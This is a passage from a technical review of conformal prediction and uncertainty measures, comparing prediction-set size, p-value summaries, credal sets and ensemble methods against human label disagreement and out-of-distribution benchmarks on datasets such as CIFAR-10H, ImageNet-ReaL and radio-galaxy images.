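| CIFAR-10H | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| MLRSNet | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| FER+ | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet-ReaL | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Only two of the 96 individual correlations between set size and human labels exceed 0.4. The highest is 0.409, for the network VGG-16 with LAC on FER+. On MLRSNet, where nearly every image has several labels, the correlations are close to zero, ranging from −0.025 to 0.066.

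Counting distinct labels is a crude measure, because an image with 49 votes for cat and one for dog has the same count as an image with 25 votes for each. The entropy of the votes separates these images (0.14 bits against 1 bit). Hagos and Lundström calculated it for the two datasets that include vote counts, and the correlations rose slightly, to between 0.03 and 0.27 on CIFAR-10H and between 0.19 and 0.46 on FER+.

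The contrast between the two halves of the table suggests that set size follows the network's probabilities, whatever the cause of their spread, which can be label noise or lack of training. In the cluster experiment of Zargarbashi and colleagues, entropy was close to its maximum far from the data, even where the label was certain. So a strong correlation between set size and softmax entropy is not evidence that set size measures noise, although Hagos and Lundström treat softmax entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

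Differences between the networks support this interpretation. On ImageNet-ReaL, LAC sets averaged 2.99 labels for the least accurate network (72.5 percent accuracy) and 1.63 for the most accurate (79.6 percent). The images and annotators were the same, so the extra labels came from the network.

The networks were mostly well calibrated, with a median calibration error of 0.024, but calibration error is also an average over inputs. In the earlier ten-label example, a classifier could give its top label a probability of 0.9 at every input and be right 90 percent of the time, yet its probabilities could not be used to tell which inputs had random labels.

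Hagos and Lundström do not report how well softmax entropy tracks human labels, so it is unclear whether the network's probabilities lacked the information about ambiguity or conformal prediction lost it when reducing them to a set size. For ResNet18 on ImageNet-ReaL with APS, set size has a correlation of 0.953 with softmax entropy and 0.316 with human labels. These figures imply only that the correlation between softmax entropy and human labels lies between about 0.01 and 0.59.

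### How the set-up affects the correlations

Some of the correlations are weak simply because nearly all the sets were the same size. Hagos and Lundström tried four error rates on each dataset and kept the one with the lowest ratio of average set size to coverage, which was α = 0.10 for ImageNet-ReaL and 0.05 for the others. This rule favours small sets, and on CIFAR-10H the LAC sets averaged 1.04 labels.

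Set size cannot have a high rank correlation with a measure that has no ties if almost all sets are the same size. If 4 percent of sets have two labels and the rest have one, the correlation is at most 0.34, even if the two-label sets go to exactly the right images. This explains why LAC's correlation with softmax entropy is only 0.29 on CIFAR-10H. Its correlation of 0.11 with human labels is therefore weaker evidence against set size than it looks, and a smaller α would have been a fairer test. Hagos and Lundström found that the correlation with human labels rose slightly as they included images with larger sets.

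On FER+ and ImageNet-ReaL, the correlations between set size and human labels were below about 0.4. Ties in set size do not explain this, because set size varied enough on these datasets to reach correlations of 0.8 or more with softmax entropy.

The researchers also left out images with empty sets. Under LAC, the network is often least decided on these images, so some of the most informative cases may be missing. Including them could move the correlations either way, because counting an empty set as size zero would rank them as the least uncertain, while Karimi and Samavi's rule would rank them as the most uncertain.

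In Hagos and Lundström's results, the columns for subset accuracy (the share of sets that match the human labels exactly) and Hamming loss (the share of classes on which the two disagree) appear to have been swapped. On ImageNet-ReaL, a Hamming loss of 0.37 to 0.59 would mean that a set and the human labels disagree on hundreds of the 1,000 classes, but LAC sets there average about two labels and annotators could choose at most eight. If the columns are exchanged, the LAC sets match the human labels exactly for 37 to 59 percent of these images, and for about 43 percent on CIFAR-10H. This would weaken the study's conclusion that the sets differ substantially from the human labels, which rests partly on low subset accuracy and high Hamming loss. The correlations do not depend on these figures.

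### Radio galaxies and sampled labels

Standard conformal prediction calibrates on one recorded label per image, often a majority vote. If eight astronomers out of ten choose one class, the calibration set records that class and discards the other two votes. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* tests a method, published by Stutz and co-authors in 2023, that keeps this disagreement:

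1. For each calibration image, draw a label at random from the annotators' votes.
2. Repeat this 100 times, which gives 100 calibration sets with the same images but different labels.
3. Compute every candidate label's p-value with each calibration set.
4. Keep the largest of the 100 p-values, and admit the label if it exceeds α.

(Averaging the p-values would guarantee coverage of only 1 − 2α, so the study took the largest.)

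The study used 1,256 images of radio galaxies, which astronomers sort by shape into two main classes, FRI and FRII, and a rare hybrid class. Eight radio astronomers supplied 4,641 new labels. Including the original labels, each image had 4.7 on average. The network was pretrained on about 100,000 unlabelled images, and the researchers then trained it on the majority votes. They reserved an eighth of the labelled images for calibration and another eighth for testing.

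Set sizes were very sensitive to the coverage level. At 84 percent coverage almost every set had one label, but at 85 percent many had two or three, and some jumped straight from one to three. The researchers settled on 87 percent and compared two conformal measures, set size and the second-largest p-value (the credal set's diameter), with two kinds of entropy. The table gives Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two quantities follow a straight line.

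| | Entropy of the annotators' votes | Predictive entropy of a Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Set size | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Second-largest p-value | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Both measures correlate slightly more strongly with the annotators than with the Bayesian network, but the test set had only about 157 images. With that many images, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.15 to 0.44, and a correlation of 0.15 has one of about 0 to 0.30. The finer scale of the p-value brought no clear improvement over counting labels.

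The paper claims that these sets express mainly aleatoric uncertainty, based on the argument about a single probability vector. But that argument shows only that the scores cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The paper itself says that poor generalisation, as well as ambiguous labels, can raise the threshold and enlarge the sets.

The experiment cannot settle the question either. The Bayesian network's predictive entropy includes aleatoric uncertainty, so a weak correlation between it and set size does not show that set size does not reflect epistemic uncertainty. The network's mutual information would have been a better comparison.

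Sampling the labels also has a limited effect, because disagreement among annotators raises the threshold equally for every image. Which images then get larger sets depends on the network's probabilities, and the network was trained only on majority votes, so it could learn about disagreement only indirectly.

The two studies do not conflict, although their conclusions sound different. The radio-galaxy paper reports "broad agreement" between set size and the annotators' entropy, while Hagos and Lundström report mostly weak or very weak correlations. But the radio-galaxy correlation of 0.30 is within the range that Hagos and Lundström found for vote entropy on FER+. A linear fit with that correlation explains only 9 percent of the variance. The radio-galaxy paper notes that the earlier study did not test the Monte Carlo method. Neither study ran both the standard and Monte Carlo methods on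 the same images, so it is still unknown whether sampling labels makes set size a better guide to ambiguity.

### Whether annotator disagreement measures noise

Weak correlations could also mean that the human labels are a poor measure of noise. Careless mistakes can make clear images look ambiguous. If each of 50 annotators has a 1 percent chance of clicking the wrong label, about 40 percent of clear images will receive two or more distinct labels. With few annotators, ambiguous images often look clear. If one person in ten would label an image differently, five annotators will still all agree 59 percent of the time.

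The number of human labels also depends on the choices annotators are given. For ImageNet-ReaL, they saw eight candidate labels and said whether each was present, so several labels can be correct at once. MLRSNet images can also have several correct labels. One aerial scene is labeled airplane, airport, buildings, cars, pavement and trees. These labels list the scene's contents and don't reflect disagreement about it. The network's sets for this image contained "airplane" and "railway station". A low correlation between set size and the number of human labels on MLRSNet, the dataset with the weakest results, is therefore little evidence about noise.

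Human votes can understate how ambiguous an image is. In the radio-galaxy study, several astronomers said that they chose FRII whenever the image was too blurred to tell, so some of the least informative images received nearly unanimous votes. The average entropy of the votes was 0.25 for images with an FRII majority and 0.40 for those with an FRI majority. The paper warns that this habit may have made the calibration scores too low and the sets too small, and suggests asking annotators how confident they are. A sharper telescope would remove some of the blur, so whether the blur counts as noise depends on whether the image is taken as fixed.

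Set size may not track annotator disagreement because standard conformal sets aim to cover the one label recorded for an image. If that label is always the majority vote, an image with 30 votes for cat and 20 for dog is always labeled "cat". A perfect model of the recorded labels would return a one-label set for this image, however closely the votes were split. Methods that calibrate on whole label distributions aim to capture the disagreement itself, but most users calibrate on single labels, as Hagos and Lundström did.

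## Benchmarks on unfamiliar inputs: set size, p-values, credal sets and second-order methods

Set size is a weak guide to how much people disagree about an image. It might still indicate epistemic uncertainty if it changes when a classifier receives inputs unlike its training data. The usual benchmark ranks familiar and unfamiliar inputs together by the score being tested and reports the AUROC, which is 50 percent for random guessing.

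Chau and colleagues ran this benchmark on set size and on their summaries of the p-values. They used one classifier for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 (a network called ResNet-56) with LAC scores. In each of ten random splits they calibrated on 5,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images, then mixed ordinary and foreign images in equal numbers. No foreign image entered the calibration set. The table covers four of the foreign sources:

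- CIFAR-100, small photographs of other kinds of object
- Fashion-MNIST, small greyscale pictures of clothes
- CIFAR-10.1, newly collected photographs of the same ten classes
- CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-10 photographs with 75 combinations of corruption and severity

| Measure (AUROC, %) | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set size, α = 0.10 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
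| Set size, α = 0.05 | 53.87 | 55.05 | 50.54 | 51.64 |
| Set size, α = 0.01 | 82.80 | 95.43 | 57.36 | 65.31 |
| Diameter | 85.35 | 92.81 | 60.09 | 68.58 |
| Generalised Hartley | 86.24 | 95.72 | 60.08 | 68.93 |
| Fuzziness | 86.08 | 96.71 | 59.84 | 68.76 |
| Entropy gap | 85.94 | 94.24 | 60.17 | 68.85 |
| Softmax entropy | 85.74 | 94.83 | 59.90 | 68.63 |
| One minus the top probability | 85.51 | 94.08 | 59.89 | 68.55 |

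The error rate α affects these results most. At α = 0.10, set size gives no information about whether an input is unfamiliar, while at α = 0.01 it detects Fashion-MNIST images slightly better than softmax entropy does. Prediction sets therefore grow on unfamiliar inputs if α is small enough. The images in CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST belong to none of the ten classes, so no set can contain the right answer, and a large set is useful only as a warning.

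The summaries of the p-values do better than set size because they use every error rate at once, but their advantage over softmax entropy is small. On CIFAR-100 the Hartley measure leads by half a percentage point, and it uses only the same predicted probabilities as entropy does. The ten splits share one trained network, so the standard errors (about 0.08 points for both measures) don't measure how much the lead would vary between networks.

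### Why set size scored exactly 50 percent

The admitting probability is the lowest probability at which a label can enter a LAC set. When it exceeds 0.5, a set can't contain two labels, because their probabilities would add up to more than 1.

Chau and colleagues computed the sizes in the table after raising the largest p-value to 1, which turns every empty set into a set with one label. If a label needs a probability above 0.5 to enter the set, every image, familiar or unfamiliar, then gets exactly one label. Set size therefore cannot distinguish the two groups, and its AUROC is exactly 50 percent.

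With α = 0.10, the probability a label needs to enter the prediction set is roughly the tenth percentile of the probabilities the classifier gives to the true labels of the calibration images. It exceeds 0.5 when the classifier gives the true label more than half the probability on over 90 percent of those images, as accurate classifiers often do. No set can then contain more than one label, so improving a classifier can remove the warning signal from its set sizes.

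The result at α = 0.05 looks like a near miss of the same kind. If every set has one or two labels, the AUROC equals 50 percent plus half the difference between the percentages of CIFAR-100 and ordinary images that get two labels. An AUROC of 53.87 then means that two-label sets were only about 8 percentage points more common among the CIFAR-100 images. The standard error was 0.66 points, eight times that of the Hartley measure. An admitting probability close to 0.5 would explain this instability, because small differences between calibration sets would then decide whether two-label sets can occur at all.

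Results on ordinary images support this explanation. Chau and colleagues also correlated set size with the classifier's loss, which is high when the classifier gives the true label a low probability. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation before and after they replaced the empty sets.

| Error rate | CIFAR-10, raw size | CIFAR-10, after replacement | Fashion-MNIST, raw size | Fashion-MNIST, after replacement |
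|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.697 | 0.697 | 0.897 | 0.897 |
| 0.05 | 0.196 | 0.206 | 0.374 | 0.374 |
| 0.10 | −0.445 | none | −0.453 | none |

The last row has no correlation after replacement because every set has the same size. Before replacement the correlation is negative, so the smallest sets, which are empty, went to the images on which the classifier did worst. Treating larger sets as more uncertain would order the images backwards at α = 0.10 and correctly at α = 0.01, with the same classifier and images.

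A single blurred photograph can produce all of these patterns. Suppose a classifier outputs the probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for the blurred photograph, and 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 for a clear one.

| Admitting probability | Clear photograph | Blurred photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 label | 0 labels |
| 0.38 | 1 label | 1 label |
| 0.30 | 1 label | 2 labels |
| 0.20 | 1 label | 3 labels |

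### Empty sets and credibility

An empty set means that even the best label fits the input worse than nearly all the calibration examples fit theirs, which suggests that the input is unfamiliar. For familiar inputs, the sets are guaranteed to miss the true label at most a share α of the time. An empty set always misses it, so at most 10 percent of familiar inputs can get an empty set at α = 0.10.

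In practice the share can come close to that limit. Suppose a classifier is always right and its true-label probabilities have no ties. With a large calibration set, conformal prediction has almost exactly 90 percent coverage, so it still misses about 10 percent of the true labels. If no set has more than one label, all the misses are empty sets, and they fall on the familiar images with the lowest top probabilities. If the classifier's error rate were 6 percent instead, at least 4 percent of familiar inputs would have an empty set, since wrong one-label sets can account for at most 6 of the 10 percentage points.

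When an empty set is used as a warning that an input is unfamiliar, familiar inputs can easily produce most of the warnings. If 1 input in 100 is unfamiliar, and half of the unfamiliar inputs and 10 percent of the familiar ones get an empty set, fewer than 5 percent of empty sets come from unfamiliar inputs. A smaller α reduces the false alarms, but it also lowers the probability a label needs to enter the set, so fewer unfamiliar inputs get an empty set.

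Credibility, the largest raw p-value, is the smallest error rate α at which the set is empty, so it doesn't require choosing α in advance. A user who flags every input with a credibility of 0.05 or less flags at most 5 percent of familiar inputs. Chau and colleagues point out that raising the largest p-value to 1 discards the credibility, and that users can report it separately.

Under LAC, credibility adds almost no information to the top probability. It is the share of calibration examples, counting the new input itself, whose true-label probability is no higher than the new input's top probability. It therefore ranks inputs in the same order as the top probability, except that inputs falling between the same two calibration scores are tied. The diameter in the first table is related to the second-highest probability in the same way, and the ties barely lower its score (85.35 percent on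 CIFAR-100, against 85.36 for the second-highest probability). So credibility should score about 85.5 percent on CIFAR-100, like the top probability. Its advantage is its scale, which gives a known rate of false alarms.

Empty sets and low credibility cannot distinguish ignorance from noise. If a label needs a probability of at least 0.6 to enter the set, the familiar fair coin gets an empty set, just as the unknown Swahili word does. Researchers who read an empty set as epistemic uncertainty and a large one as aleatoric would therefore classify the same coin's uncertainty as either, depending on α. Empty sets and low credibility also fail to flag confident mistakes, such as the photograph that EfficientNet labelled a typewriter keyboard.

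### Testing novelty with a separate score

Conformal p-values can also test for novelty directly, with a score that ignores the labels. A simple choice is the distance from an input to its nearest training example. The test takes three steps:

1. Compute the distance for each of 99 calibration inputs that played no role in training.
2. Compute it for the new input.
3. Count the calibration distances that are at least as large, add one for the new input and divide by 100.

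If only four of 99 calibration inputs lie at least as far from the training data as the new one does, its p-value is 5/100. By the same counting argument that gives the coverage guarantee, an input from the same source as the calibration data has a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5 percent of the time, whatever the distance measure.

This test can distinguish the coin from the word. Tosses of a familiar coin lie close to the training data, so they usually get a large p-value even though the outcome is random. A word far from any in the training data gets a small p-value, even if the classifier is confident about its meaning. If the classifier is wrongly confident about the word, credibility instead gives the coin the lower score, because the coin has the lower top probability.

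The guarantee limits false alarms but not how many unfamiliar inputs the test misses, which depends on the distance measure. The test also applies to the input, not the label, so a photograph of a cat from a new make of camera may be far from the training data even though it is easy to label. The novelty p-value therefore belongs alongside the prediction set but does not change what the set's size means.

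### Choosing which predictions to reject

Selective prediction, the other common benchmark, rejects the inputs with the highest uncertainty and measures the classifier's accuracy on the rest. Chau and colleagues averaged this accuracy over rejection rates from 0 to 90 percent. They used 1,000 evaluation images per split, all from the same source as the calibration data, so there was no distribution shift.

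| Measure (average accuracy, %) | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set size, α = 0.10 | 86.08 | 91.38 | 84.29 | 87.06 |
| Set size, α = 0.05 | 86.06 | 94.57 | 84.07 | 86.45 |
| Set size, α = 0.01 | 84.46 | 95.96 | 83.35 | 82.86 |
| Generalised Hartley | 87.31 | 97.82 | 85.14 | 88.07 |
| Softmax entropy | 87.31 | 95.10 | 85.05 | 85.14 |
| One minus the top probability | 87.28 | 96.73 | 85.30 | 86.88 |

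The best α for set size is 0.01 on Caltech-101 and 0.10 on the other three datasets, so anyone rejecting predictions by set size would have to tune α on each dataset. The Hartley measure requires no such tuning and beats the best of the three set sizes by 0.85 to 1.86 percentage points.

The Hartley measure clearly outperforms scores based on the classifier's own probabilities on ImageNetV2, where it beats the best of them by 1.2 points. It ties with entropy on CIFAR-100 and does slightly worse than the top probability on Tiny ImageNet.

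This advantage depends on using LAC. When Chau and colleagues switched to APS or the related scores RAPS and SAPS, the top probability beat all five of their summaries in all seven combinations of dataset and model. On foreign images, at least one summary still beat the top probability on four of six sources under APS and RAPS, but none did under SAPS.

The best weighting of unlikely labels also depends on the conformal score, so no one summary is best for every conformal method. Another summary in the paper gives the third label one third of the runner-up's weight and the fourth label one sixth, a faster decline than the Hartley measure's 0.58 and 0.42. The Hartley measure did better than this steeper summary under LAC in all five conditions with at least 100 labels, but the steeper summary did better under APS in all seven.

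Selective prediction cannot show whether a measure separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, because rejecting noisy inputs also raises accuracy, and a measure that mixes the two can therefore score higher than a purely epistemic one. Suppose that 80 of 100 inputs are clear and always classified correctly, 10 are familiar but noisy, and 10 are unfamiliar, with a 50 percent error rate on both the noisy and the unfamiliar inputs. A measure of total uncertainty rejects the 20 uncertain inputs first, and accuracy on the remaining 80 is 100 percent. A purely epistemic measure rejects the 10 unfamiliar inputs first but does not rank the noisy inputs above the clear ones, so its expected accuracy after 20 rejections is about 94 percent.

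### Formability and its rivals

The studies of set size and p-values discussed so far used one trained classifier. Zargarbashi and colleagues compared quantities from full conformal prediction with methods that represent uncertainty about the classifier itself. Their rivals included:

- ensembles
- Monte Carlo dropout
- the Laplace approximation
- distances to training examples in the network's internal features
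- softmax entropy

They ranked errors on scientific papers linked by citations, on photographs, and on multiple-choice questions answered by small language models. On photographs they also ranked unfamiliar inputs, including CIFAR-100, house numbers from Street View (SVHN), corrupted photographs and classes held out from training.

At detecting errors, formability variance came close to the best rival on citation networks and photographs, but softmax entropy was better on the language tasks. The difference in size between full and split conformal sets detected errors poorly on all three. On unfamiliar photographs, formability's results depended on the kind of shift and were weaker on images with added Gaussian noise. No rival was best in every case either, and the researchers compared formability with the best one in each.

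To test formability under varying noise, the researchers grouped 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images by how much about 51 human labellers disagreed on each, from unanimous to strongly divided. Every method became worse at ranking errors as disagreement grew, but formability stayed close to the best method in each group. It also stayed among the best with training sets of as few as 50 labels or as many as 3,000.

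The most similar measure is regret, which Bibas and co-authors proposed in 2019. Regret also refits the model once for each candidate label, but adds up the formabilities without weighting them by the labels' probabilities, then adds one and takes the logarithm.

This small change reversed the results. Formability variance was much better at detecting errors on familiar images, while regret was better at detecting foreign images. The weights may explain this, as two invented inputs with two labels each can show.

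| Input | Probabilities | After a refit with the less likely label | Formability variance | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately familiar and ambiguous | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 rises to 0.55 | 0.050 | 0.10 |
| Unfamiliar, with a confident classifier | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.02 rises to 0.60 | 0.023 | 0.46 |

At the unfamiliar input, the model's prediction changes sharply as soon as someone proposes the other label, which suggests that few data support its confidence. Formability variance multiplies this change by the label's low probability, 0.02, and so ranks the unfamiliar input below the ambiguous one, whereas regret ranks it far above. Classifiers are confident on unfamiliar images often enough for this difference to matter. When the task is to detect errors on familiar images, discounting the unlikely label is sensible because a confident classifier is usually right.

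The main drawback of the refits is that they took more computation than any other method of estimating epistemic uncertainty in the comparison. The researchers ran the refits for all candidate labels in one batch, and they estimate that running them one at a time would take between ten and a hundred times as long.

### The same predictions as a distribution and as a credal set

A benchmark score depends on the underlying network, the way a method represents its uncertainty and the formula that reduces this representation to a number. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, held the network fixed in order to study the other two. Their procedure was as follows:

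1. Train a model that gives several predictions per input. They used six kinds, including ensembles of five networks and Monte Carlo dropout with ten runs, and trained each ten times.
2. Treat the predictions as equally likely members of a distribution.
3. From the same predictions, build a credal set out of each label's lowest and highest probabilities.
4. Apply three measures of epistemic uncertainty to the distribution and three to the credal set.

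The measures for the distribution were mutual information, the sum over labels of the variance in each label's probability, and the Wasserstein distance, which adds up how far the predictions lie from one central prediction. The measures for the credal set were the entropy gap, the generalised Hartley measure and the diameter. The table shows averages over the six kinds of model. The first two columns use CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, and the third compares photographs of ships with corrupted versions.

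| Measure | Representation | SVHN (AUROC, %) | Fashion-MNIST (AUROC, %) | Corrupted ships (AUROC, %) | Selective prediction on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | distribution | 76.6 | 86.4 | 82.5 | 98.07 |
| Variance | distribution | 76.9 | 84.7 | 83.0 | 98.15 |
| Wasserstein distance | distribution | 81.7 | 87.3 | 85.1 | 98.23 |
| Entropy gap | credal set | 78.0 | 87.4 | 79.3 | 97.64 |
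| Generalised Hartley | credal set | 83.0 | 88.0 | 85.6 | 98.22 |
| Diameter | credal set | 80.4 | 86.3 | 84.6 | 98.19 |

The choice of formula matters at least as much as the choice between a distribution and a credal set. The Hartley measure is the best detector in all three AUROC columns, but the Wasserstein distance comes second on SVHN and the ships, ahead of the other two measures computed on the same credal sets as the Hartley measure. The six measures perform almost equally in selective prediction. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models' high accuracy before any rejection and to the measures rejecting similar inputs.

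Formability estimates the variance in the second row. That variance has the lowest AUROC of the six on Fashion-MNIST and the second lowest on SVHN, even though here it is computed directly from ensembles and dropout runs, without any refits. The variance itself therefore seems to be a mediocre detector of unfamiliar inputs, so poor estimates of it are unlikely to be the only reason formability lags on some of them.

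The entropy gap did worst on the ships and in selective prediction. One of its defects is that it can stay the same when the range of plausible probabilities widens. If a coin's plausible chance of heads runs from 0.5 to 1, the entropy runs from one bit to zero, so the gap is one bit. If the chance could be anything from 0 to 1, the gap is still one bit, but the diameter rises from 0.5 to 1. The Hartley measure agrees with the diameter when there are two labels, but the computation grows quickly with more labels because it runs over every subset of them. Ten classes have 1,024 subsets, and for 100 classes the calculation is infeasible. Credal sets made from conformal p-values are an exception, since their nested structure reduces the Hartley measure to a short sum.

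### A credal set that measures distance

Ensembles can disagree too little about foreign inputs, because their members learned from the same data in the same way. Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, build the credal set from the training examples near an input instead:

1. A trained network turns each image into a list of numbers, its embedding.
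2. Each training image gets a weight between 0 and 1 that is higher the closer its embedding lies to that of the new image.
3. The weights in each class add up to that class's evidence, and the class's share of the total evidence is its estimated probability.
4. The method keeps every distribution whose likelihood under this evidence is at least 95 percent of the highest possible. The lowest and highest probabilities it gives each label then define the credal set.

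The distributions kept in step 4 lie within a distance of log(1/0.95)/e of the estimate, where e is the total evidence and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The credal set therefore widens as the evidence runs out. For three inputs that all have an estimated chance of heads of one half, the formula gives these ranges:

| Total evidence near the input | Plausible chance of heads |
|---|---|
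| 100 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.34 to 0.66 |
| 0.01 | almost 0 to almost 1 |

The first row is a coin the model has learned well, and the last is one it has learned nothing about. LAC would give all three rows the same set size.

Löhr and colleagues compared this method with six other ways of building credal sets. They trained on CIFAR-10, repeated each run three times and ranked inputs by the entropy gap. Their method had the highest AUROC on all four sources of unfamiliar inputs. The table compares it with three of the other methods, including the credal wrapper, which follows Wang and colleagues in using the lowest and highest ensemble predictions.

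| Method (AUROC, %) | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | SVHN | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from nearby examples | 93.1 | 92.9 | 98.0 | 94.1 |
| Credal wrapper | 91.8 | 91.2 | 97.1 | 92.0 |
| Credal Bayesian network | 86.7 | 86.6 | 89.2 | 87.2 |
| Efficient credal prediction | 85.9 | 85.7 | 91.1 | 87.1 |

They also blurred and degraded microscope images of blood cells in steps and measured the average width of the probability intervals. Accuracy fell sharply with each step. The intervals based on nearby examples widened much more than those of the rival methods, which widened only a little. This result depends on the embedding, because if the network maps an unfamiliar image close to familiar ones, the evidence is high and the credal set is narrow.

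Neither Wang and colleagues nor Löhr and colleagues included a conformal method, so their results cannot rank prediction sets against credal sets from ensembles. Scores from separate studies cannot settle the ranking either. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, set size at α = 0.01 scored 82.8 percent and the credal wrapper scored 91.8 percent, but the two studies used different networks and training protocols, and the network alone could account for much of the difference. Zargarbashi and colleagues come closer to a direct test by ranking the same images with a conformal quantity and with ensembles. However, that quantity is the gap between two set sizes, and most users have only the split conformal set.

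### Whether the benchmark measures ignorance

Löhr and colleagues caution, citing a 2025 paper by Li and co-authors, that their results compare methods on a task the methods weren't designed for. Bayesian and ensemble methods measure uncertainty about the label, while the benchmark tests whether an input comes from another source. A good classifier may rightly be sure of the label of a cat photographed by a new camera, which counts as a new source, but have little information about a rare dog breed in the usual dataset. An accurate measure of epistemic uncertainty would rank the dog above the cat, which would lower its score on the benchmark.

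The scores on CIFAR-10.1 may be an example of this. Its images show the same ten classes as the training data, and no measure in the first table scored above 60.2 percent on them, which is close to guessing. But a measure of ignorance about labels need not flag a clear photograph of a truck just because it was collected later.

The difficulty is different with CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST. None of the ten labels is right for a picture of a shirt, so the label-based measures reflect how strongly the classifier happens to prefer one wrong label to the others.

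Löhr and colleagues note that their method compares the input with the training data directly, though they do not claim to resolve the problem. This comparison makes the method better suited to the benchmark, which tests something close to distance from the training data, but not necessarily a better measure of ignorance about the label.

The benchmark can also give a high score to a measure that cannot tell foreign images from ambiguous ones. Suppose 95 percent of familiar images are clear, 5 percent are ambiguous, and a measure gives ambiguous and foreign images values from the same high range. It ranks a foreign image above every clear one and, on average, above half of the ambiguous ones. Its AUROC is 97.5 percent, although it separates foreign from ambiguous images no better than chance. Softmax entropy is in principle such a measure, as the examples of the unknown word and the fair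 coin show. It nevertheless came within half a point of the best p-value summary on CIFAR-100.

Second-order methods miss the shared bias that Jiménez and colleagues describe, so they do not provide a firm standard to replace the benchmark. Suppose that five networks trained on CIFAR-10 all give a house number the same class probabilities, with 0.95 for "truck". Mutual information and variance are then zero, and the credal set built from the predictions is a single point. All three measures indicate no epistemic uncertainty about an image that none of the networks has any basis for classifying. A mismatch between set size and an ensemble's disagreement may therefore come from an error in either measure, and the two may match because they share the same error.

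Zargarbashi and colleagues cite the same work for a further limit, which their cluster experiment also showed. Nobody can measure the noise at an input while epistemic uncertainty there is high. For familiar images, repeated human labels offer a way to measure the noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues grouped 1,000 photographs by human disagreement, but used the groups only to rank errors. Ranking the most disputed of these photographs against unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100 or SVHN would show whether set size, or any alternative measure, responds to epistemic uncertainty or merely to difficulty.

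## Trials of conformal methods that add model uncertainty

Because a single threshold mixes noise with model error, several research groups have tried to add information about epistemic uncertainty from an ensemble, a Bayesian posterior or repeated human labels. Some methods widen the prediction set where epistemic uncertainty is high. Others use credal sets, which are sets of label distributions. They either return a credal set instead of a set of labels, or use an ensemble's credal set to choose the labels.

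Most of the trials test only whether a conformal set's size responds to epistemic uncertainty. Showing how much of the size comes from that uncertainty is harder.

### Ensembles of quantile models

Conformalised quantile regression (CQR) moves its predicted lower and upper bounds by the same distance at every input. Rossellini, Barber and Willett modified the method in 2024 so that the distance depends on how much an ensemble disagrees. The version of their method called UACQR-S (the first two letters stand for "uncertainty-aware") has four steps:

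1. Train many quantile models and combine their predictions into a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x).
2. Measure the ensemble's disagreement g(x), the standard deviation of the members' predicted bounds.
3. For each calibration example, compute how far the outcome lies outside the bounds and divide by g(x).
4. Take the usual threshold t and return the interval from l(x) − t·g(x) to u(x) + t·g(x).

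A second version, UACQR-P, sorts the members' predicted bounds and uses their order to set the interval.

UACQR-S calibrates only the term that contains the ensemble's disagreement, so this term also has to correct any error in the noise estimate. Suppose the predicted bounds lie 2 units either side of the centre at every input, and the ensemble's standard deviation is 0.1 at familiar inputs and 1 in a data gap. If calibration multiplies the standard deviation by t = 1.5, the interval extends 2.15 units either side of the centre at a familiar input and 3.5 in the gap.

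Suppose the quantile models underestimate the noise, so that familiar inputs need 2.5 units either way. Familiar inputs make up nearly all the calibration data, so t rises to about 5 and the interval in the gap extends 7 units either way. The extra width in the gap has grown from 1.5 to 5, although nobody knows any less about that input.

### A Bayesian model of the scores

*Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* proposes EPICSCORE, which leaves the original model and score as they are and fits a Bayesian model to the scores:

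1. Train a model and choose any nonconformity score, such as the absolute residual.
2. Split the calibration data into two parts.
3. On the first part, fit a Bayesian model that predicts the distribution of the score at each input. Averaging over its posterior gives F(s | x), the probability that the score at x is at most s.
4. Replace each score with F(s(x, y) | x), its predicted percentile at that input.
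5. Find the threshold t for these percentiles on the second part, and admit every outcome whose percentile is at most t.

With the absolute residual as the score, the interval is the prediction plus or minus F⁻¹(t | x), the residual at percentile t under the Bayesian model. The interval widens in a data gap because the plausible models disagree there about how large the residuals are, so the average of their distributions is more spread out.

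The table shows this calculation for an input in a data gap and, for comparison, two familiar inputs, assuming that the predicted residuals are normally distributed with an average of 1 and that t is 0.90.

| Input | Spread of the residuals | Uncertainty about their average | Combined spread | Interval extends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, little noise | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.51 | 1.65 either way |
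| In the data gap | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.30 | 2.67 either way |
| Familiar, much noise | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.30 | 2.67 either way |

The interval in the gap is wider than at the quiet familiar input, as intended, but it is the same width as at the noisy familiar input. The Bayesian model contains the information that distinguishes the gap from the noisy input, but step 3 loses it by averaging. EPICSCORE's interval width therefore depends on both kinds of uncertainty without separating them.

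The posterior also describes uncertainty about the scores, which is not quite the same as the original model's uncertainty. If a region has little training data but plenty of calibration data, the Bayesian model estimates the large residuals there with little uncertainty. The interval is then wide because of the original model's errors, but the Bayesian model treats the whole width as known spread.

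For classifiers, one form of EPICSCORE amounts to APS applied to label probabilities averaged over the posterior. These averages are one half for both coins, so the coins again get the same set.

#### What the tests of EPICSCORE measured

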